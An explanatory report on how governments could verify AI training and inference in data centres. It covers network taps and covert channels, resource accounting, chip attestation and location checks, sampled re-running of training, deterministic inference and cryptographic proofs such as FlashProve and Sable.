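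An operator can also hide messages in permitted traffic. When a server opens a connection, it chooses a port number from about 28,000 possibilities, and that choice can carry nearly 15 bits of information. To prevent this, the device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would overwrite such numbers with random ones and send packets on a fixed schedule. If one side alone supplied the random numbers, it could hide its own messages in them, so each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two.

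Some leaks would remain. Language models choose among likely words partly at random, and re-running cannot always reproduce the choice exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Across 200,000 chips at full load, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact re-running would close this channel. An operator could also fake hardware failures and encode about 1,000 bits a day in the moment at which each answer breaks off.

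A thousand bits a day is far too little to move a model, but it would be enough for some research results. An operator that secretly tested 1,000 training recipes would need only ten bits to learn which one worked best. The device does not limit hidden messages into the data centre, because users can type whatever they like. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps at the edge cannot deal with secret work with a very short answer, and that the verifier would also have to check how the chips spent their time.

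### Accounting for time and memory

Resource accounting compares the declared work with all the work the chips could have done. The verifier re-runs samples to learn how much time and memory each type of workload needs, adds up what the declared work needed, and subtracts that total from the site's capacity. If little is left, the operator had no room for a large hidden workload.

Real clusters always have some capacity that the declared work doesn't account for. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours available each day, and the declared work accounts for 2.16 million of them. The remaining tenth could be maintenance, waiting time or a hidden training run. At Colossus 2, a tenth of capacity would reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. The record therefore has to account for idle time as well, and a power meter could help confirm that idle chips were really idle.

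Hidden work also needs memory. In a memory challenge, the verifier fills all the free memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it within a deadline. An operator that had overwritten some of the data with a secret model would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, which takes longer. Ordinary memory responds in about 0.1 microseconds, memory in another server in 1 to 2 microseconds, and a very fast disk in 3 to 6 microseconds. According to the system overview, timing noise on a carefully tuned connection is small enough for the difference to be detectable. However, Cankaya knows of no demonstration of a network probe distinguishing one server's memory from another's.

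The challenge also interrupts work. Filling the working memory of a whole pod takes tens of minutes, and filling its disks takes hours. The challenge is therefore better suited to occasional checks, such as confirming that no hidden model is present before an approved workload begins. It cannot show what happens after that workload replaces the random data.

### What has been built

Cankaya and colleagues have not built their device. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. The separate components are more mature. Researchers at Rice University built a device that removes hidden messages from traffic at 100 billion bits a second, although it assumes that one party owns and trusts it. Hashing hardware also appears fast enough. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one mid-range programmable chip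 could hash about 410 billion bits a second, while a cluster of 100,000 chips serving text would send out about 320 billion. Disks to store a year of that text would cost around €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

The engineering company Amodo Design has compared types of tap and is investigating whether optical splitters work at the speeds of internal links. It has also run initial experiments on wiping memory, which the system overview describes as early-stage. Resource accounting is even less developed, and Cankaya refers to work on it that others have not yet published.

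It is also unclear how much ordinary traffic an operator could explain. The verification scheme requires all or nearly all outgoing data to follow from known inputs, but engineers log in, software sends error reports, and a cloud provider's customers run programs that the provider knows little about. Cankaya asks other specialists how feasible the requirement is. A dedicated inference cluster seems a much better place to start than a general-purpose cloud. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration with one inference server, one tap and one server for checking in a few months.

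### Chips that report on themselves

Chips could also keep the record themselves. An H100 already has counters for its operations, memory accesses and data transfers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers these counters the cheapest basis for a meter but the weakest against a cheating operator, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

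A signed statement is harder to forge than a counter reading. Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, depends on a chain of trust that begins in the factory:

1. The manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software and settings in use and signs it with a key that derives from the factory key.
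4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.

Anyone who copies the factory key can sign any statement they like, so the later steps are worthless if the first one fails.

Attestation usually goes together with a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that isolates a program and its data even from the machine's owner. An operator could use this environment to show that it ran a particular safety test without revealing the model. But even if a chip attests to an approved workload at one time, the operator could still run something else on it at another time. A complete record would require a log that nobody can reset or switch off, and an inventory of every chip that should have one.

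The technology also has to cover a whole cluster, because large training runs use thousands of chips. Ansari, relying on a source from 2025, reports that the protection on Nvidia's chips did not yet cover workloads spread over several chips, and that Nvidia had indicated it would add this in its next generation. Similar environments on ordinary processors have a poor security record. Researchers repeatedly broke Intel's version, SGX, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt.

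Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A second processor would sit with the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. The second processor would count operations, record fingerprints of the training data and erase its secrets if someone opened the enclosure. Because all the chip's instructions and data would pass through it, it could also support a claim that the chip did no other work, which ordinary attestation cannot. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

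Ansari grades 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". FlexHEG, on-chip meters and attestation strong enough for a regulator are rated "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Attestation that builds on existing commercial products is rated one step closer to deployable. The list does not include network taps.

### Why a rival may not believe the chip

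A valid signature proves only that whoever produced it had the key. An American regulator checking an American company can reasonably rely on Nvidia's factory keys, but a Chinese verifier checking the same data centre cannot. The American government might compel Nvidia to hand over the keys, or to add a hidden mode in which the chip does one thing and signs a statement about another.

When American inspectors check American chips in China, they may trust the design, but the operator can take the chips to a state laboratory and try to extract the keys. The Chinese government would suspect that the chips contain a way to leak its secrets or disable the chips. With Chinese chips, the suspicions would be reversed.

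Taking chips apart would not reliably reveal hidden faults. Researchers have created such faults by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, and these are almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. In 2026, Ilhan and colleagues surveyed ways to verify chip manufacturing and concluded, according to Cankaya and colleagues, that no single technique is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build nuclear-inspection electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

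Cankaya therefore advises researchers to give low priority to AI chips that rival states could both trust. In his design, the verifier trusts its own tap, and the operator recomputes every fingerprint to check that the tap sends nothing else. The two sides have to agree only on simple parts such as the optical splitter, which is made of fused glass fibres and contains no logic. Ansari is less pessimistic about trustworthy chips and argues that they only have to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than impossible. That would help against an operator that opens a chip after delivery, but not against a fault that the designer built into it.

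### Checking where chips are

A set of chip logs is complete only if no chip has disappeared from the inventory. A location check can help with this. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable message and measures how long the chip takes to return a signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply reveals much less, because a poor connection or a deliberate delay can cause it. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near a server in a permitted country, but it cannot find a missing chip. An operator that extracted the chip's signing key could also have another device reply in its place.

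Brass and Aarne, whose work Ansari cites, estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Ansari rates the software version as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. The H100 already has security features that could support it. The Chip Security Act, which US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. The bill is aimed at smuggling, and a chip in the right country can still be used for a forbidden training run.

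### Choosing between cables and chips

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Upfront cost | Time to deploy | Chips already installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taps at the edge of the site | Its own taps and the isolation of the building | Under 0.01% of the data centre | Weeks or months as a design goal, once a device exists | All, if the site can be isolated |
| Taps on internal links | Its own taps and the isolation of the building | 0.2 to 1.5% of the data centre | In phases; at least a year before copper taps enter production | Optical links first |
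| Attestation with existing features | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to its owner | No published estimate | Near-term for commercial uses; research needed for hostile operators | H100 and some later chips |
| New metering hardware such as FlexHEG | The designer, the factory and the enclosure | No published estimate | 5.5 to 8 years | Few, until new hardware replaces them |

The cost figures for taps exclude guards, shielding and the computers that re-run samples, which would probably cost far more than taps at the edge. The target in the system overview is for the complete system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

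For a domestic regulator, the inside route is easier to start with. Cloud providers already record which customers use which chips and for how long, and Ansari rates these records as "currently deployable". Attestation could strengthen the records without requiring guards in every data centre. Between rival states, taps are more credible, but each government would have to accept foreign sensors and continuous monitoring around some of its most valuable facilities, which may be harder to achieve than the engineering.

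The two routes would work best together. Chip meters could expose secret computation that produces only a short output, which taps at the cluster's edge would miss, and data from the taps could show that a chip had signed false logs. But Ansari cites an estimate that leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. A programme that began now would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. Because so few companies make advanced chips, governments could require meters in nearly all of them, but Ansari warns that production may not stay this concentrated for much longer than the work would take.

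## Re-running samples of declared training and inference

An operator could account for every hour of chip time in its log and still record a training run as inference, or name one dataset and train on another. To check for false entries, the verifier can repeat part of the declared work on hardware it trusts and compare the results, a method known as recomputation. Baker and colleagues borrow the distinction between correct and complete declarations from nuclear inspections and financial audits. Recomputation tests whether a declaration is correct, while the verifier needs taps, meters and chip logs to show that it is complete.

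Repeating all the work would take as much compute as doing it the first time, so practical schemes re-run only a sample. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the scheme that later proposals build on. Chinchilla was a language model trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

### From a snapshot back to a training run

Shavit's scheme starts inside the chip and ends in a separate cluster that both sides trust:

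1. At random moments, on average once every ten days, the chip's firmware briefly stops the chip and computes a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The operator keeps the weights themselves. The fingerprint goes into memory that only the firmware can write, or to a server that the verifier trusts.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. It gives the verifier fingerprints of these too.
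3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read the stored fingerprints. For each one, the operator has to name the transcript of the run that produced it.
4. The operator loads that transcript into the trusted cluster, which has no connection to the outside. The verifier picks some segments of the run and re-runs them, to see whether each checkpoint leads to the next.
5. Programs on the same cluster check whether the run complied with the rules, for example on total computation or on the kind of data.

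A large model does not fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only a slice of its weights. A slice is still enough to identify the run, because it contains millions or billions of numbers. Even if the verifier rounded each number to a single bit, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible slices. The slice that the firmware recorded is a nearly inevitable result of training on particular data in a particular order, and Shavit thinks it plausible that an operator would find it very hard to construct a different training history that ends in the same numbers.

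The verifier would need to inspect only a few chips to catch a large training run. Shavit calculates that if an operator owns 100,000 H100s, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. Smaller runs require more inspections: to catch runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, the verifier would need about 232,000 a year. Shavit estimates that this would occupy 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed in 2021.

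These numbers depend on the snapshot firmware running on every chip, and Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the security features the firmware needs. Later designs keep the last three steps but establish the record in other ways, such as the network taps in Cankaya's system.

Because the trusted cluster handles the operator's actual code and data, re-running can check more than the size of a run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests it could show whether a developer followed its safety case, a written argument that a system is safe.

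### How many samples are enough

Let f be the share of the records that is false, and let the verifier pick k records at random after the operator has committed to all of them. Each pick has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a true record. The chance that all k picks do so is (1 − f) multiplied by itself k times, and in every other case the verifier has picked at least one false record. The chance of catching the operator is therefore:

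P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

To have a 95 per cent chance of sampling at least one false record, the verifier needs about 3/f random samples, where f is the fraction of records that are false. That is about 300 samples if 1 per cent of the records are false, and about 3,000 if 0.1 per cent are.

The sampled share has to be measured in chip time. If the verifier picked records with equal probability, a day's work by a million chips would be no more likely to be picked than a single chat. It can avoid this by picking random chip-hours and checking which workload filled them. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes up about 40 per cent of a year's work for 10,000 H100s, so six random chip-hours have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the run. At Colossus 2, the same run takes up about 0.27 per cent of the year's work, and the verifier would need about 1,100 chip-hours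 for the same chance.

The computation needed to re-run the samples depends on how finely the operator divides the run. If the operator saves 10,000 checkpoints during a run of 10^26 FLOP, re-running 300 segments takes 3 per cent of the original computation. With 100,000 checkpoints it takes 0.3 per cent, but the operator has to store ten times as much data. Shavit notes that a single checkpoint may take up terabytes, and at five terabytes each, 100,000 would fill 500 petabytes. He also warns that operators would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

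The verifier can also divide the model instead of the run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that splits a model's layers into blocks and commits to the numbers that pass from one block to the next. A customer can then choose a few layers and steps and re-run only those.

Instead of picking steps purely at random, an early method gave priority to those that changed the weights most. *ReplayAudit* (2026) seals a set of readings for every training step, sorts the steps into groups by those readings, and picks at random within each group. The sample then includes unusual steps, and the operator still cannot predict which steps will be chosen. AFTUNE and ReplayAudit both cover fine-tuning that a customer has paid a company to do, a far smaller job than training a leading model.

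The formula assumes that re-running a false record always exposes it. If re-runs expose only half of the false records they check, the verifier needs twice as many samples. If some false records pass every re-run, taking more samples will not find them. How often false records pass depends on how closely two honest runs agree.

### Why honest runs disagree

To repeat a segment, the verifier needs everything that influenced it. The transcript must contain the training code and its settings, the data in their exact order, and the seed, the number from which the software derives all its random choices. Each checkpoint must include the state of the optimiser, the part of the program that uses past errors to calculate the next change to the weights. The type and number of chips, the software versions and the number format also affect the result.

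Even with all of this, two runs can give slightly different numbers, because computers round. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip divides sums of thousands of terms among many small processors, and the order in which it combines their results can change with the type of chip, the number of chips and the number of requests it handles at once.

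*LLM-42* (2026) attributes much of the variation in language models' answers to this effect, which can change a reply even when the prompt and all the user's settings stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 hardware and software configurations in three number formats and notes that users often cannot control such conditions. A verifier therefore cannot count on recreating them unless the operator recorded them at the time.

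In training, the differences between two repetitions of the same run grow slowly, because each step starts from the result of the last. Restarting every segment from a stored checkpoint prevents the differences from accumulating across segments, but the verifier still has to decide how large a difference to accept within each one.

### Proof-of-learning and the margin of error

Jia and colleagues, whose 2021 method Shavit adapts, wanted to let developers prove that they had trained a model and not stolen it. They called the method proof-of-learning. The verifier first checks that the initial weights look random. It then chooses pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, re-runs the training between them, and accepts a segment if

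‖W − W′‖ < ε

W is the weights in the operator's later checkpoint, and W′ is the weights from the re-run. The vertical bars mean the distance between these two lists of numbers, and ε is the largest distance the verifier will attribute to rounding.

A verifier can set ε by repeating honest segments on every permitted type of chip and measuring how far apart the results are. If a segment moves the weights by 100 units and honest repetitions end up to 1 unit apart, an ε of 0.5 will reject some honest operators. An ε of 2 will hardly ever do so, but it will also accept a record that is wrong by 2 per cent of the distance the weights moved. Longer segments accumulate more noise and need a wider margin. *OVIG* (2026) warns that such margins leave room for attacks, especially as segments get longer.

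A small margin of error does little harm when a rule limits the size of training runs, because 10^26 FLOP is far too much computation to hide within it. It is more worrying when a rule limits what a model may learn, because small changes in the same direction can add up over thousands of segments.

Researchers later showed that an operator could forge records that passed the early proof-of-learning checks. To counter this, newer schemes fix more of the run in advance and compare more than the end point of each segment.

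Shavit's version, proof-of-training-transcript, has to withstand a stronger opponent than a model thief. The operator knows the true history of the run, and a state might be willing to spend more on forging a history than the training itself cost. Shavit therefore judges a scheme by how long a check takes and how long a successful forgery would take, and the forgery should take too long to be worthwhile.

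Shavit proposes several ways to make a false training transcript harder to pass off. The operator could commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot yet know what weights a later snapshot will contain. Every run would have to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that nobody could report one long run as several short ones. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so its transcript would have to refer back to that model's own transcript. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that the operator has to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face. Shavit leaves a provably secure scheme to future work.

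Proof-of-training-data has the narrower goal of showing that a stated dataset, and nothing else, produced a model. Committing to the data in advance helps here too, and so does a first test that takes little compute. Models usually predict text they have just trained on better than similar text they have never seen. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on its declared data, the verifier has good reason to re-run that segment of training in full. The test is weaker at finding undeclared data, since the verifier would have to guess what to look for.

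OVIG compares gradients, the numbers that determine the direction in which training changes each weight, rather than measuring only how far apart the final weights are. Different types of chip produce slightly different gradients even when the training is run honestly, so OVIG accepts differences up to a limit based on measurements of such runs. Its designers chose this approach because they consider bit-for-bit repetition hard to achieve in software optimised for fast training.

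### Settling a disagreement

When a re-run gives a different result, the two sides need to find the step where the runs first diverged. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* does this with a binary search. The developer and an auditor each train the model and store fingerprints of the weights after every step. They then compare the fingerprints from the middle of the run. If these match, the runs diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The two sides repeat the comparison at the middle of that half, and continue until they reach a single step. A run of 10,000 steps needs at most 14 comparisons. The search works only if two honest parties get exactly the same weights, so the scheme also controls the rounding differences between their chips.

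No verifier could afford to retrain a whole leading model this way, but a verifier could use the same search within a sampled segment. Searching a segment of 100 steps takes at most seven comparisons.

Both sides also have to trust the machine that does the re-running. Shavit admits that a cluster that both trust and that can run every operator's code may be hard to maintain. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) gives the job to several computing providers and guarantees the right result if at least one of them is honest. This suggests that two rival states could use a cluster with machines from each side, so that each government has to trust only its own. Cankaya's design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* follows similar reasoning. Its sealed environment repeats each computation, cross-checks the results and releases only an answer in a format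 that both sides agreed on beforehand. Cankaya would replace this environment with cryptographic proofs, which need no re-running, if they became practical.

### Re-running a model's replies

Inference is easier to repeat than training. The weights stay the same, each reply is a small job with a clear beginning and end, and the verifier needs only the model, the prompt, the seed and the settings. Since the reply already exists, a trusted machine can also process it in one pass instead of generating it word by word.

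The seed makes the check much more exact. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, and the software then draws one at random. If a model gives "blue" a 60 per cent chance and "grey" 40 per cent, either word is plausible, so without the seed the verifier learns little from seeing one of them. With the seed, the verifier knows that the software drew, for instance, 0.35, which falls in the range for "blue". If rounding changes the 60 per cent to 59.9, the result differs only when the draw falls between 0.599 and 0.600, which happens once in a thousand tokens.

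*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built on this principle. The verifier uses a trusted copy of the model to find which token it would have chosen at each point, then measures how far the actual reply departs from those choices. The test detected wrong sampling settings and simulated software faults. It also detected 4-bit quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save money, from at most 300 tokens. Its AUC on that task was above 0.999, meaning that when one honest sample is compared with one from the quantised model, the quantised one looks more suspicious in more than 999 cases out of 1,000. A quantised model is a close copy of the original, so an entirely different model should be easier to detect.

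The false-alarm rate depends on where the verifier sets the threshold, so it can't be read from the AUC alone. If one honest sample in 1,000 exceeded the threshold, a verifier checking 3,000 samples a day would get about three false alarms. It could handle these by testing a longer stretch of output from the same server. The method requires no extra computation from the provider, and Karvonen and colleagues have released software that connects it to vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models.

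Other researchers try to remove the noise instead of allowing for it. vLLM and its competitor SGLang now offer modes in which the same prompt always gives the same reply. LLM-42 limits the extra work to requests that need it, such as audits. It generates text at full speed, checks the tokens with a repeatable calculation, and goes back to the last correct token if the results differ. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by calculating with whole numbers, whose sum is the same in any order. Network taps depend on exactly reproducible replies.

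Exact arithmetic removes the margin of error when comparing results, but verification still relies on sampling. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* describes re-running a random sample as a statistical check, not a proof. Its experiments showed that honest machines produce matching results, but a protocol against dishonest ones still has to be designed.

Whole verification systems are not yet as precise as the best individual tests. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that current prototypes leave about 1 per cent of a server's output unexplained. Checking more samples does not reduce that share, because the check accepts it as noise. The essay estimates that the share would have to fall below 0.01 per cent before re-running alone could reliably slow training substantially. Above that level, the verifier would need to account for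 more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation or wipe their memory every few minutes.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task, such as a programming problem. The model tries the task many times, another program scores the attempts, and the chips then adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so inference is a large part of the work, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out.

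An operator cannot commit to the training data at the start of a run in which the model generates that data. Shavit identifies this as a gap in his scheme. The model also changes during the run, typically every few minutes, so the verifier has to know which version generated each attempt. If the attempts involve web pages or other outside programs, the transcript has to include their responses, since these may differ when the attempt is re-run.

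In principle, the operator could commit to the current weights, then to the attempts those weights produced, and then to the updated weights. The verifier could re-run attempts to check that they came from the committed weights, and re-run a training step to check that training on those attempts produced the updated weights. Both checks would have to work despite numerical noise, and there would be far more to store than in a run whose data are known from the beginning.

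The drafters of a limit on training must also decide which part of this work counts. If generating attempts uses four-fifths of a 10^26 FLOP run, the steps that change the weights use only 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A rule that counted only those steps would allow a run five times as large as the drafters intended.

Rules that allow only inference face the same difficulty. A model's attempt at a programming problem looks like any other reply, and it becomes training data only if the operator later trains on it. Permitting only models on an approved list helps, because replies from a newly updated model would not match those of any approved model. But this depends on how well the check can tell a real mismatch from noise, which is why the unexplained 1 per cent matters so much.

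### Inference first, or training as well

In late 2026, researchers disagreed about whether to build inference-only verification or training verification first. The question had become more pressing in September, when the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes both options. Inference-only verification would show that chips do nothing but run permitted models, and it could support a worldwide halt to training. Training verification would check that training stays within agreed limits, so some training could continue.

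*AI 2040*, a plan that Lui cites, recommends verifying inference first and training later. A comment in the online discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* agrees and suggests auditing finished models until training verification is ready. The technical argument for this order is good, because a model's replies are small and take little compute to repeat, the tests for them are further advanced, and the verifier only has to compare them with a short list of approved models. Even Lui, who warns against relying on this approach, calls training verification arguably the more demanding task.

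Starting with inference could also make a halt less expensive. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to make sure they stayed off. Verification would let operators switch them back on to serve customers. He expects a treaty to be more likely if the tools are nearly ready.

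Interviewed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the philosopher Wesley Holliday describes a proposal for a ten-year pause during which manufacturers would make only chips that run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. This would limit the supply of new training chips, but it would not change the chips already installed. Most chips that run AI can also train it, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of its treaty research, so a verifier would still have to check what the installed chips do.

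Lui objects to putting most of the technical and political effort into one approach. She does not consider inference-only verification useless, nor does she want researchers to work only on training verification. A system that can verify only inference is useful only if governments agree to stop training altogether, and Nautilus reports that the United States and China have so far refused even to slow AI through regulation. They might accept a limit on training more readily than a halt. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), for example, proposes a slowdown under which some research on stronger models continues.

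Verifying inference and verifying training both need commitments, random samples, trusted machines and repeatable arithmetic, so work on inference is also progress towards verifying training. Training verification also needs the transcripts, the storage and the staged commitments for reinforcement learning, which will not be ready when a government asks for them unless someone works on them in the meantime. This is a strong reason to fund both programmes, even for those who expect inference verification to arrive first.

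Reinforcement learning also complicates the inference-first route, because a verifier has to show that apparent inference is not feeding a training run. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* originally left open whether anyone could meet its thresholds at short notice. Its author has since added that this is probably feasible, and expects prototypes of some of the measures within a few months.

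## Cryptographic proofs of training and inference

Re-running a sample requires a trusted machine that holds the operator's model. Developers are reluctant to hand over their weights, and rival states may never agree on which machine to trust. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for such a machine, because it lets an operator show that a computation was done correctly without revealing private inputs, in this case the weights. In November 2026, Anthropic demonstrated such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters, though only for short texts and at many times the cost of running the model. Proofs of large training runs are still far from feasible.

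### How a proof of inference works

Anthropic's prototype is called FlashProve. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the company built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. A proof takes four steps:

1. The operator commits to the weights by publishing a fingerprint of them. This takes about 39 minutes, once per model, and gives the verifier a file of 6.5 MB.
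2. The operator runs the model on a prompt and records the intermediate results.
3. The operator constructs a proof that the output follows from the prompt and the committed weights. One H100 gets through about 110 tokens a second, or roughly nine seconds for a request of 1,024 tokens.
4. The verifier runs a checking program on the fingerprint, the prompt, the output and the proof. The proof is about 19 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

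The verifier can check the result without repeating the work because two different polynomials have the same value at only a few points. Suppose an operator claims to have added the lists (1, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 2) and got (3, 1, 5), where the last number should be 4. The verifier treats each list as a polynomial, so the first becomes 1 + 0x + 2x², and asks for the value of all three at a random point. At x = 10 the first two are 201 and 212, which add up to 413, but the claimed sum gives 513. This single comparison tests the whole list, and the false sum would have passed only at x = 0.

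Real proofs apply the same idea to multiplications and to far longer lists. The operator must commit to its record before learning the random point, so it cannot adjust the numbers to pass. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system in which the record for a text of 16,384 tokens contains about 600 billion numbers. Solberg calculates an error probability of 2^−103, or about one in 10^31.

To keep the weights secret, the operator mixes random numbers into the commitment and the record. Each proof uses up some of this protection, so an operator using FlashProve has to make a new commitment after about 16 million requests. Sable doesn't add the random numbers. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights, so he intends the current version for models whose weights are already public. A verifier with its own chips could re-run those models with a small fraction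 of the compute.

### The price of a sample

Help Net Security reports that FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as the serving program vLLM, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. This is still a large improvement on an earlier system, VerInf. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

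Proving every reply would take too much computation, but a provider could prove a sample. If a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing, proving one comparable request in 1,000 adds about 7 to 9 per cent to the total. Proving one in 100 would nearly double it. These estimates use the time vLLM takes to process a prompt as the baseline. Generating a reply token by token takes longer, so proofs would add a smaller percentage in a real service.

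For a large service, proving even one reply in 1,000 may be more than the verifier needs. About 300 random proofs would usually catch a provider that used the wrong model for 1 per cent of its replies, and one H100 could produce them in about 47 minutes at FlashProve's speed. A service that answers a million requests a day could easily do this, but one that answers 10,000 would have to prove 3 per cent of its replies to get the same assurance in a day.

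Some proof systems use the operator's own commitment to choose which samples to check, so a dishonest operator can keep making new commitments until the sample misses the false part. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that this takes only 12.5 milliseconds for a system called SLP, so SLP needs an outside source of randomness.

A verifier can also check only a sample of the computation behind a single reply. SLP proved five of the 163 blocks of a 70-billion-parameter model in about 21 minutes, without hiding the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full proof with fingerprints of the intermediate results. The operator then reveals only the values along a few paths through the network, which the verifier chooses at random. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut proving time from minutes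 to milliseconds, but the verifier learns nothing about the other paths.

### Why honest replies can fail

FlashProve faces bigger obstacles than cost on a real service. Its proofs use whole numbers, whereas AI chips normally use rounded floating-point numbers, so the proof covers an integer version of the model. Its strict test also assumes that the model always picks the highest-scoring token, but commercial services often choose among likely tokens at random.

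Solberg reports that the top-ranked token of FlashProve's integer model differed from that of the 16-bit original at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. If disagreements occurred independently at the lower rate, all 100 tokens of a reply would match less than once in 1,000 times.

Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Anthropic tested 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, and none matched the integer model's top-ranked token at every position. The researchers only scored these replies and did not run the full cryptographic check. But a regulator that demanded exact proofs of stored replies would have had to reject all 192, even though no one had substituted another model.

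The most direct solution is to serve the integer model to customers, as Sable requires. Sable's proofs then cover the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens and where the reply ends. The loss of quality seems tolerable. On two Qwen3 models with 30 and 32 billion parameters, the integer versions scored 1.4 to 1.7 points lower on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Solberg's program generated text at 79 per cent of the speed of a standard 8-bit version when serving 32 users at once. A developer would still have to rebuild its serving software and re-test the integer model, since earlier safety results would come from a slightly different model.

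Another solution is to allow some departures from the model's first choice of token, as FlashProve does with an optional rule that checks every token of a reply. Ticong points out that passing this check does not show how the text was generated. If the limits are generous, a reply from a similar but cheaper model might also pass.

FlashProve-Next leaves the provider's software unchanged. It records the floating-point computation and later proves that randomly chosen blocks are correct to within a rounding margin. Song tested the margin on more than 1.8 million blocks from five models, and it rejected no honest block. Under the default settings, however, a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work per proof.

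| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model with a full-strength proof | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens | Not comparable, because it proves samples |
| Proving time, as a multiple of running the model | 70 to 95 | 41 to 50 | About 103 |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 111 to 500 MB | 8 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Intended, but the security proof is incomplete |
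| Works with ordinary floating-point serving | Only under the looser rule | No | Yes, within a margin |

The multiples have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. FlashProve's multiple is relative to prompt processing in highly optimised software, Sable's is relative to Solberg's own integer program, and FlashProve-Next's is relative to answering one request at a time.

### What Anthropic proved and what it tested

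Anthropic used Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments that a computer can check, to prove that the FlashProve protocol is complete (an honest operator's proof passes), sound (a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing), and zero-knowledge (the proof reveals nothing about the weights).

The release contains two checking programs, a slow one written in Lean and a fast one written in C++ for everyday use. The soundness theorem applies only to the Lean program. The two programs agreed on every test proof, but tests cannot rule out that the fast one would wrongly accept some other input. A verifier could use the fast program for routine checks and the Lean program for any proof that matters in a dispute.

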